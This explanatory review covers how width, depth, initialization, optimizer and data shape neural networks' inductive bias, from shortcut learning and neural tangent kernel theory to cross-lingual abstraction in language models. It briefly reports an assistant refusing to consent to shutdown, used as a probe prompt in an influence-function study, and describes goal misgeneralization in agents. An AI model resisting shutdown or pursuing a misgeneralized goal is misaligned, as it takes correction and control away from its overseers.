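# How Network Width, Depth and Training Data Change What Neural Networks Prefer to Learn: The Theoretical Accounts

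## What are inductive bias, width and depth?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Usually many different functions would match those examples equally well. Inductive bias is a learner's preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well. "Preference" here means only that one kind of solution keeps turning up when the same training procedure is repeated many times. This preference can change when engineers make a network wider or deeper or give it more data, and larger models do seem to rely on more abstract features of their inputs. Researchers have several competing explanations for this.

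Suppose every training image shows either a red square, labelled 1, or a blue circle, labelled 0. A network can label all of them correctly using either the rule "red means 1" or the rule "square means 1". For a red circle, the colour rule gives 1 and the shape rule gives 0, and the training images give no evidence about which answer is correct.

Both rules have the same training loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels, because they give identical outputs on every training image. They also agree on any red squares and blue circles held back as a test set. Only images on which the cues disagree can show which rule the network has learned.

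Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, created this situation deliberately. In their drawings of simple objects, colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly during training, and the test images then mixed the cues. All three kinds of network they tried relied mainly on colour, with little variation over ten random starts. In two of them, agreement with every other cue fell to 33.3%, which is chance level for three classes. The third, a convolutional network, also picked up a little of the other cues. They also prove that the colour-rule and shape-rule solutions both have zero training loss and do not overlap, since no function can label a red circle both 1 and 0. There are also mixed solutions, which follow colour on some conflicting images and shape on others.

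For AI systems that act, the two rules can be two goals. An agent whose training fits both the intended goal and another one may competently pursue the other goal in new situations, a failure called goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares it to learning a shortcut reward function. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that any training environment that is ambiguous between goals carries the risk. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies goal generalization empirically, using agents from over 100 training pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

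### The parts of a network

One hidden layer is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Such a network computes

f(x) = (s/n) · Σᵢ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to n.

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values. Hidden unit i takes a weighted sum of the pixels with its own weights wᵢ, replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU), and contributes to the output with weight aᵢ. The factor s multiplies the whole output. The survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses a network of this form to show that changing s alone alters how far the hidden weights move in training.

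Width, n, is the number of units in each layer, so a network with n = 200 computes 200 weighted sums side by side in each layer. Depth, L, is the number of layers or residual blocks, so a network that passes an image through twenty layers has L = 20. A residual block is a group of layers that adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. This lets information about colour pass through unchanged while the block adds information about shape.

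A hidden feature is a property of the input that the hidden units represent and the output can use. For example, a unit represents colour if its value is large on red images and near zero on blue ones. Before training, the random starting weights determine the hidden features. Choosing these weights is called initialization, and a typical method draws each one from a bell curve centred on zero. Gradient descent then trains the network by repeatedly computing how the loss would change with each weight and moving all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of the training examples.

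A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number that measures how similar they are. If that number is much higher for a red circle and a red square than for a red circle and a blue circle, a learner that uses the kernel will tend to give the red circle the same label as the red square. A parameterization is a set of rules for how initial weight sizes, multipliers and learning rates depend on network size. The 1/n in the formula above is one such rule.

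### What settles the choice when the loss cannot

Architecture is one influence on inductive bias. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data with two features: a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut that was less predictive but stronger in the input. They measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would. Linear models were nearly unbiased. A single hidden layer with a nonlinearity created a bias toward the shortcut, and deeper networks were more biased when the shortcut was 64 times stronger than the core feature and 85% predictive. This is in tension with the idea that larger networks move toward abstract features, though these networks were small and the data artificial. It is also consistent with Scimeca and colleagues' finding that networks of every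 architecture they tested preferred colour, though to different degrees.

A network's initial weights also affect which features it learns to use. Scimeca and colleagues shifted the weights of networks that relied on shape by varying amounts, then retrained them. As the shifts grew, the networks gradually switched to colour, whereas networks that relied on colour continued to do so even after large shifts. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that a linear classifier could read colour more accurately than shape from the upper layers of untrained networks. This remained true after training on data where the two cues predicted the label equally well. Ease of extraction can even outweigh how well a feature predicts the label. In a separate task without images, a five-layer network relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time than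 on a harder one that matched it 90% of the time.

The size of the initial weights also affects which solution a network learns. This is easiest to see in a diagonal linear network, a toy model in which the coefficient on each input is built from products of two weights. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known result that, among all solutions with zero training error, large initial weights lead to the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and small initial weights to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose colour enters the input at strength 2 and shape at strength 1, and the output must equal 1. Large initial weights then give coefficients of 0.4 for colour and 0.2 for shape, so colour supplies 0.8 of the output and shape 0.2. Small initial weights give 0.5 and 0, so shape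 has no effect on the output. The data, the architecture and the final loss are the same in both cases.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect what a network learns. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, using images in which the colour of a small corner patch also revealed the answer. At test time they swapped the patch colours. The network trained with SGD reached 66.6% accuracy, and the one trained with Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, reached 86%. A network that used only the patch would have scored zero, so both must have used the digits to a fair extent, Adam's more than SGD's. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue from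 cases like this that researchers should treat the optimizer as a source of inductive bias on a par with architecture and data. They present their own experiments more as illustrations than as proof.

The amount of data, N, works differently, by changing how much a rule's errors count. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses coloured digits in which the colour rule is simpler to encode than the digit rule but usually predicts the label less well. Each rule can be scored by the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to correct its errors. If the colour rule takes, say, 1,000 fewer bits to state but a tenth of a bit more per example to correct, the digit rule has the lower total after 10,000 examples. With the red squares and blue circles, the colour rule never errs, so another million examples would not change the difference in total bits between it and the shape rule.

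### Why making a network bigger is not one operation

A unit in the second hidden layer adds up n terms, one for each unit in the first hidden layer. With independent random weights, the typical size of this sum grows as √n, so widening the network from 100 units per layer to 10,000 makes the sum ten times larger, and the growth compounds with more layers. To prevent this, the initial weights have to shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the network widens.

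Simon and colleagues explain that scaling the last layer's weights by 1/√n gives a very wide network whose hidden features barely change in training (the lazy regime), while scaling them by 1/n forces the hidden weights to move more, so the features change. Both are valid ways to widen the same network, but they lead to different kinds of learning. The best learning rate can also depend on width. Under the standard parameterization it falls as width grows, so an experimenter who keeps the learning rate fixed may be comparing a well-tuned small network with a badly tuned large one. Under the maximal update parameterization (μP), which keeps the features changing by a similar amount at any width, the best learning rate stays nearly constant.

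Depth raises the same difficulty. In a network of residual blocks, each block adds to a running total, which grows out of control as the number of blocks increases unless each contribution shrinks. The usual remedy is to multiply each block's output by L^(−p), where L is the number of blocks. With p = 1, the features change smoothly from block to block, and with p = 1/2, they change more like a random walk. According to Simon and colleagues, realistic networks such as transformers (the design behind current language models) reach qualitatively different solutions under the two choices, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

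We therefore can't say whether larger networks use shape more without knowing how the experimenter scaled the weights and learning rates. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues' finding on depth holds for the training recipe they used, but might not hold for a different one.

### Notation

One more quantity needs a definition. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, also work with squares and circles in red and blue. They average a network's hidden activity over each of the four combinations and subtract the circle average from the square average, once among red images and once among blue ones. This gives two directions, u_red and u_blue, that both encode shape. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them:

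A = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

A score of 1 means that the network encodes shape in the same direction whatever the colour. Measuring A requires all four combinations of shape and colour, so in the running example it would mean feeding the network red circles and blue squares, which were not in its training data. Even a high score would not show whether the output depends on shape.

| Symbol | Meaning | Possible confusion |
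|---|---|---|
| n | Width | Simon and colleagues also use n for the number of examples |
| L | Depth | Scimeca and colleagues use L for the number of classes |
| N | Number of training examples | |
| s | Output scale | α in Simon and colleagues |
| p | Depth exponent | |
| A | Abstraction score | α in Yang and colleagues |

The original papers use the letter α for different quantities. Besides the two uses in the table, it stands for the strength of a feature in Hermann and colleagues and the number of examples per input dimension in Anguita and colleagues. With a subscript, it is the size of the initial weights in Simon and colleagues.

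### What a network can represent, what it reaches first and what it ends with

Claims about network size and inductive bias often conflate three questions: which functions a network can represent, which it learns first during training, and which it computes when training ends.

The networks in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment preferred colour even though they were capable of using shape. Networks trained on all combinations of the cues, with shape as the label, followed shape. Capacity can matter in smaller networks, though. Within one family of convolutional networks, about 1,200 parameters were enough to fit the colour labels and about 17,600 to fit the shape labels, so a network between those sizes may be able to learn only the colour rule. These figures don't separate what a network can represent from what training finds, because the test was whether training got the error below 1%.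 A network with fewer parameters might be able to represent the shape rule but never find it in training.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves the order of learning in a simple case. It studies a two-layer network whose correct label depends on whether two inputs differ (the XOR function), while a third input matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. SGD learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The network then classifies most examples correctly by a comfortable margin, so learning slows and the XOR feature stays suppressed. If λ is small enough, accuracy on the exceptions tends to zero, even with roughly enough data to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. If λ is a fixed constant, the paper's preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR and keeps the shortcut in a separate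 group of units. Whether the early solution is also the final one therefore depends in large part on how many exceptions the data contain, and the example of red squares and blue circles contains none.

Similarly, *Shape or Texture* (2021) followed a ResNet50 network through 18 stages of training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It reports that the network's internal representation was very sensitive to texture at first and shifted toward shape later, mostly because sensitivity to texture declined. This matters when comparing networks of different sizes. If a large network learns faster than a small one and both train for the same number of steps, the large one may look more abstract only because it is further along.

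A test with conflicting cues shows which cue dominates a network's output, but *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) cautions that the losing cue may still be present in the hidden layers. For example, Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on images with a digit in the top half, which usually predicted the label, and a car or truck in the bottom half, which always did. On the worst-performing group of test images, the SGD-trained network scored 0.81%. After they retrained only its last layer on balanced data, it scored 71.04%, so its hidden features already contained most of the information it needed, but its output had not been using it.

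Two networks with the same outputs can differ internally. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, constructs a pair that start with identical features and predictions and differ only in the relative size of each neuron's input and output weights. They also finish with identical predictions, but in one network all the neurons share the learned feature, while in the other a single neuron carries it and the contributions of the rest vanish.

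## What move toward abstract features has been observed?

As language models get larger, they tend to treat texts with the same meaning more alike, even when the texts share few words. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its size usually means its number of parameters, or weights. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models with different parameter counts, so it doesn't show directly whether width, depth or data makes the difference.

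Researchers use the word "abstract" for at least three things. Thematic influence means that the training texts that most affect an answer share its theme, not only its tokens. Feature sharing means that the same internal features respond to a sentence and its translation, or to the same fact in two formats. Parallel directions means that a concept has the same direction in the network's hidden activity whatever the context, which the abstraction score A measures. These properties need not occur together. For example, a model could use the same features for an English sentence and its French translation while encoding "true" in different directions in history questions and in arithmetic.

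### From shared tokens to shared themes

The early evidence comes from Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They estimated how the probability of an answer would change if the training data contained one more copy of a given text. Retraining a model for every text would cost far too much, so they used influence functions, which estimate the change from gradients:

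influence(z) = −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here f is the log probability of the answer, L(z) is the loss on training text z, G describes how strongly changes in the weights affect the model's outputs, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The influence is positive when learning from z would make the answer more likely. A value of 0.1 means the answer would become about 10% more likely.

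"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" compared models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, searching at least 10 million training texts of 512 tokens each for those that most influenced a model's response. In one exchange, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of tokens with the exchange, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind a ship's computer called Hal, and another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

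Other prompts gave similar results. When the answer was a joke about Justin Bieber governing Canada, the smallest model's top 50 texts all contained keywords from the joke, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news and parodies. For a word problem about selling clips, the smallest model drew on a legal dispute over clips used to support an elevator, while the largest model drew on worked mathematics.

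In the same paper, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for each of two prompts, translated the prompts into Korean and Turkish, and measured the texts' influence on the translated prompts. That influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew gradually with model size. The trend might partly reflect how poorly a small model handles Korean or Turkish.

Simple factual prompts, such as one about how economists measure inflation, are one exception. The 100 most influential texts often contained the needed fact at every model size, so there was less room for a shift. Another exception is that influence fell to nearly zero when a text's key phrases came in reverse order, which is odd if the model had stored the fact in an abstract form.

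Grosse and colleagues present these findings as qualitative. Their method estimates the effect of small changes around the final weights, so it would miss a large reorganization during training. The only language model on which they checked the estimates against a more direct calculation had 810 million parameters. Individual texts also seem to matter less in the largest model. For a prompt about trading off helpfulness against harmlessness, the example text they show for the smallest model has an influence of 0.681, enough to roughly double the answer's probability. The example for the largest model has an influence of 0.126. A list of the most influential texts may therefore leave out more of what shaped a large model's answer.

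### Features shared across languages

Looking inside the models avoids the need to trace answers back to training data. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They then recorded which features responded to paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, and computed

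overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version).

If a paragraph activates 300 features in English and 300 in French, with 100 in common, the overlap is 100/500, or 0.2. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

The overlap in features between languages was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output. It was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model. Features can also be shared across formats. One that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in astronomical measurements, a table of costs and journal citations, though Lindsey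 and colleagues show this only for Haiku.

This comparison is between two models that differ in more than size. The smaller one is probably the 18-layer research model in the companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which used dictionaries of up to 10 million features for that model and up to 30 million for Haiku. A bigger dictionary can split one concept into several narrower features, which could raise or lower the overlap.

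The overlap score also rises with the length of the text, which could mean that it was measuring stray activity unrelated to meaning. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested this by comparing the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs. Last sentences overlapped more than first sentences when the paragraphs were translations of each other, but less when the paragraphs were unrelated. This is consistent with a model building a fuller representation as it reads, though they caution that the result is preliminary.

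A broader comparison by Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (August 2026), found no steady effect of size. They studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the subject, such as "I" and "she", and copied the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) from one run into the other. The head mattered if the verb form changed to match the other subject. They then correlated the maps of important heads between languages, and the average was 0.59 among languages that conjugate their verbs.

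They repeated the analysis, on fewer languages, for five BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion, and two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. Similarity rose with size in some families but levelled off or barely changed in others. Across saved versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, from 1,000 to 300,000 training steps, similarity generally rose, so longer training can increase sharing at a fixed model size.

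Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that a model answered correctly, which removes one way a large model could look more abstract just by being more competent. But both results could be right, because they measured the location of attention heads for one grammatical task, while Lindsey and colleagues measured features across whole paragraphs.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examines the effect of more data by comparing models that each learned a single language and shared no training text. The similarity of their internal representations rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and for the larger datasets it stayed clearly above the level for shuffled sentence pairs. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained multilingual models on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations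 even when no language dominated.

The features that languages share do not always capture shared meaning, though. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which followed a BLOOM model from 6 billion to 341 billion training tokens, reports that most of the overlap between Hindi and other languages came from features that detect punctuation and parentheses. It also reports that Hindi and Arabic may keep features of their own even late in training.

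### Does sharing show up in behaviour?

Several studies have measured whether learning in one language helps in another. *ATLAS* (2025) is one of the few that vary model size and the number of training tokens separately. Both affected transfer between languages. Size had the larger effect, although the gain was modest for pairs in which learning either language helps with the other. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) also finds that larger models transfer more knowledge between languages, with smaller gains at the largest sizes.

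Part of the apparent improvement in transfer between languages as models grow may come from how researchers measure it. Larger models score better in every language, so accuracy in Swahili, for example, can rise even if no more knowledge transfers from English. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing accuracy in the target language with accuracy in the source language. Within the Gemma 3 family, transfer improved with size, but much more slowly than raw accuracy suggested. Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters already kept 50–80% of their source-language accuracy in the target language.

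*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) reports that scaling made internal representations more similar across languages but gave only limited gains in the consistency of answers. It suggests that similarity may be necessary for consistency but not sufficient.

### Do concept directions become more parallel?

There is much less evidence here. Suppose someone fits a simple shape classifier to a network's hidden activity on red images and then tests it on blue ones. Yang and colleagues derive an approximation in which the classifier's error rate falls as A rises. If the error rate is 2% when A is 1, it is about 15% when A is 0.5 and 50%, no better than guessing, when A is 0.

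Much of the work on language models concerns truth directions, which separate true statements from false ones. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) studied models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and reports weaker separation in the smaller ones. In discussing its limitations, the paper suggests that abstraction of truth may emerge more clearly with scale, but it did not run a controlled test of this.

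*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It measured how far truth directions rotate when a prompt includes extra context. In models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, relevant context generally rotated them more than random context did, while in models with 3 and 4 billion it generally rotated them less. The paper suggests that this is because wider models have room to give different contexts different directions. If so, width could make directions less parallel. But each of the four models came from a different family, so something other than size may be responsible.

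Larger models may also be better at rearranging concepts when prompted. *Context Is King* (2026) used prompts that gave familiar concepts, such as the months, a new order. Even a model with 2 billion parameters formed a rough internal map of the new order, and within each model family, larger models formed more accurate maps. This is arguably a form of abstraction, but a very different one from a direction that stays the same in every context.

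Other 2026 work suggests that parallel directions are far from universal in current models:

- *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) looked for the direction that most promotes a concept in each of eight neutral contexts. Similarity between contexts increased in later layers but stayed below a cosine of 0.2 in most models.
- Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions depend on the layer, the type of task and the instructions.
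- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found general and domain-specific truth directions side by side. The best general direction was 85% accurate on logical claims and 100% accurate on a set about insider trading.

### What else changes when a model gets bigger?

Larger models usually get more data, more layers and a different learning rate, so comparing two finished models rarely isolates one cause. The BLOOM results show that the length of training alone can change how much a model shares across languages. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) found that similarity in how context shifts concepts was more closely related to models' competence than to their parameter count. It also warns that capability and data quality may be confounded.

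Measurements of similarity between networks can favour larger models. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the popular idea that more capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show two ways this convergence could appear by accident. For common measures that compare whole representations, the score expected from unrelated networks grows roughly as width divided by the number of test examples. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

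The correction shuffles the examples so that images no longer match their captions, then finds the score τ that the mismatched data rarely exceeds. A raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, raw scores of 0.3 and 0.5 both become roughly 0.12 if their thresholds are 0.2 and 0.43 respectively.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between language-model capability and one standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each example's ten nearest neighbours. Some convergence therefore survives the correction, but in which inputs are close together, not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what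 they compare as well as in whether they are local or global.

### Observations to check the theories against

1. With more parameters, training texts affect answers more through shared themes and less through shared tokens, at least for reasoning and role-playing. Simple factual prompts show less of a shift.
2. English training text gains influence on Korean and Turkish prompts as models grow.
3. Haiku shares more features across languages than a smaller model, mostly in the middle layers and especially between languages with different scripts.
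4. Cross-language similarity can rise with more data, or with longer training at a fixed size.
5. The attention heads used for verb agreement do not become steadily more similar across languages as models grow.
6. After correction for width and depth, more capable vision and language models agree more on which inputs are neighbours, with much weaker evidence that their overall geometry converges.
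7. No clear trend with size has emerged for parallel concept directions, and relevant context may rotate truth directions more in larger models.
8. In the small networks that Hermann and colleagues trained on artificial data, greater depth increased reliance on an easy shortcut.

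## Why can a very wide network learn without changing its features?

The simplest theory to test against these observations describes networks so wide that training barely changes their hidden features. Such a network can still fit its training data because tiny changes to a great many weights add up to a large enough change in its output. Its inductive bias then depends on choices the engineer makes before training, such as the depth and the type of layer, and widening the network further does not change that bias.

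### How tiny movements add up

Consider the two-layer network

f(x) = n^(−1/2) · Σᵢ aᵢ · φ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to n.

This is the earlier formula with the output scale s set to √n and a general nonlinearity φ in place of ReLU. The initial weights are typically about 1 in size and have random signs, so many of the terms cancel. The factor n^(−1/2) then keeps the initial output about 1 in size at any width.

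Suppose the output on a training image x is too low by an amount r. With squared error and learning rate η, gradient descent changes the weights of unit i by

Δaᵢ = η r · n^(−1/2) · φ(wᵢ·x)

Δwᵢ = η r · n^(−1/2) · aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) x,

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Both changes are of order n^(−1/2). When they feed through to the output they pick up another factor of n^(−1/2), so each unit raises the output by about 1/n. The n units together raise it by an amount that doesn't depend on n. There is no cancellation this time, because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that raises the output.

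At a width of 100, each weight therefore moves by about 10% of its initial size, and at a width of 10,000 by about 1%. These figures omit a constant that depends on the task but not on the width. The wider network has a hundred times as many units, and each contributes a hundredth as much.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured how much the weights changed in networks with three hidden layers, trained for about 131,000 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. As the width n increased, the relative change fell as 1/√n in the input and output weights and as 1/n in the weights between hidden layers.

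The hidden features barely change either. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) treats the values of all n units in a layer as one vector, whose length is about √n. In the lazy regime, a training step moves this vector a distance of about 1 at any width, so the relative change again falls as 1/√n.

### From small movements to a fixed kernel

Because the weights stay so close to their initial values θ₀, a first-order expansion describes the network well throughout training:

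f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and the gradient ∇f lists how much the output would change with each weight. The largest terms left out combine two weight changes within the same unit. Each has three factors of n^(−1/2), one from the formula for f and one from each weight change, so n of them add up to at most about n^(−1/2). The random signs of the aᵢ make many of these terms cancel, which brings the total closer to 1/n. Karkada derives the same 1/n rate for a three-layer linear network.

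The expansion is linear in the weights but nonlinear in the image. The entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) act as a fixed set of features, one per weight, and training only changes how much each feature contributes.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that a single function of two inputs then governs training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of the gradients at those inputs. For the two-layer network it is

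K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·x′) (x·x′)].

K(x, x′) measures how much a training step that raises the output on x′ also raises it on x. The part with φ comes from training the output weights, and the part with φ′ from training the hidden weights. The hidden layer therefore contributes to learning even though no single unit in it changes much.

The formula is an average over n randomly initialized units, so its value approaches a constant as n grows. Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. In one of their experiments, 200 steps of training visibly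 increased the kernel of a network with 500 units per layer, but hardly changed that of a network with 10,000.

If training uses very small steps on the average squared error over N examples, the output on any input x changes as

df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the label of example xⱼ. If the initial output is zero, the fully trained network computes

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

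Here y is the list of training labels, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training example. This formula is kernel regression, a much older method that predicts a new label from the labels of similar examples. If the network's initial output is nonzero, its predictions away from the training data include an extra random term. Zhu (2026) removes this term in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* by starting with pairs of identical hidden units, with output weights of +1 and −1 in each pair.

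### Which functions come first?

The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that keep their form as the network trains and change only in strength. A function g is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ if averaging K(x, x′) g(x′) over the inputs x′ gives λ g(x). The part of the network's error that lies along g shrinks with training time t as e^(−λt), so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

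A very wide network can learn some patterns much faster than others. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern was almost constant across images, so a very wide network would correct its average output about 42 times faster than it would learn the next pattern. The smallest eigenvalue sets how long the whole fit takes (*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2019).

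Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, give an approximate formula for the eigenvalues. It covers kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, as the NTK of a fully connected network does. The eigenfunctions are then close to polynomials in the principal directions of the data, the independent directions along which the images vary. A polynomial of degree d has the eigenvalue

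λ ≈ c_d × (the product of the variances of the d directions it uses, counting repeats),

where c_d depends on the kernel. Suppose two directions each have a variance of 0.1. A pattern that is linear in one of them has the eigenvalue 0.1 c₁, while a pattern that depends on their product has 0.01 c₂. Unless c₂ is much larger than c₁, the network learns the linear pattern first.

The network therefore usually learns smooth functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. But it could learn a linear pattern along a direction with a variance of only 0.001 after the product pattern above. Karkada and colleagues prove the formula in two limiting cases for data with a bell-curve distribution, and find that it works well on several real image datasets.

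### Shape and colour with two eigenvalues

Let c be +1 for a red object and −1 for a blue one, let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and write the labels as +1 and −1. Suppose the kernel is

K(x, x′) = 4cc′ + ss′.

Over all four combinations of colour and shape, the colour function c has eigenvalue 4 and the shape function s has eigenvalue 1.

Suppose the network is now trained only on red squares, labelled +1, and blue circles, labelled −1. In this kernel a blue circle is the opposite of a red square and adds no further information, so we only need to compare new images with a red square. The kernel value between two red squares is 4 + 1 = 5, and between a red circle and a red square it is 4 − 1 = 3. The prediction for a red circle is therefore 3/5, or 0.6, so the network gives it the same label as a red square. The solution is f = 0.8c + 0.2s, the same split between colour and shape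 as in the diagonal linear network with large initial weights.

The two parts of the solution grow in a 4:1 ratio from the first step. Training for longer or adding a million more red squares and blue circles would not change this ratio.

The eigenvalues also control how fast the network learns when the training data contain all four combinations. The error falls to 1% of its initial value after 1.15 units of time if the label follows colour, and after 4.6 units if it follows shape.

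One red circle labelled −1 would overturn this toy kernel's preference for colour, because f = s is the only combination of c and s that fits all three kinds of image. A kernel on real images has many more eigenfunctions and could fit one red circle as an exception, so changing its preference would probably take many such examples.

The formula from Karkada and colleagues suggests why colour might have the larger eigenvalue in practice. Changing an object's colour alters every pixel inside it in the same way, creating a lot of variance along one direction. Telling a square from a circle depends on fewer pixels, and perhaps on products of their values. This fits the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues observed, though nobody has shown that their networks were in the lazy regime.

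### What the limit predicts about scale

Past some width, widening a network further doesn't change what it prefers to learn, but it does keep reducing the effect of the random initial weights. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) trained sets of 20 networks that differed only in their initial weights, and found that the variation in their outputs fell as 1/√n, where n is the width. Test error fell too, but averaging the outputs of several networks of intermediate width gave a similar improvement. A wider network can therefore do better on test data because its outputs are less noisy, without any change in which features it uses.

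No new features appear at any width. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) makes the same point about infinitely wide networks that learn by Bayesian inference, whose fixed kernel prevents them from learning representations. In the lazy limit, a hidden layer's abstraction score A would be the same before and after training. Longer training made BLOOM's internal processing more similar across languages, but it could not do so in this limit. The features stay fixed because of one particular way of widening a network, and μP avoids this.

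**Depth.** Adding a layer does change the kernel. Jacot and colleagues give the rule

K_(L+1) = K_L · D_(L+1) + S_(L+1),

where S_(L+1) measures how similar two inputs look to the untrained network just below its output, and D_(L+1) does the same using the slopes of the nonlinearity. In a fully connected network, however, the approximation from Karkada and colleagues implies that depth can change only the constants c_d. Depth could then change how quickly the network learns quadratic patterns relative to linear ones, but not the order of two linear patterns. If colour and shape were both linear in the pixels, every depth would give the same 4:1 ratio. The limit thus allows for Hermann and colleagues' finding that deeper networks relied more on an easy shortcut, provided that the two features differ in degree, but someone would have to compute the kernels to see whether it predicts the right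 direction.

Changing the type of layer has a broader effect on the kernel. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across an image, so its kernel depends on how patches of two images compare as well as on the overall angle between the images. *Neural Tangents* (2019) is a software library that computes the infinite-width kernels of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks without training any network.

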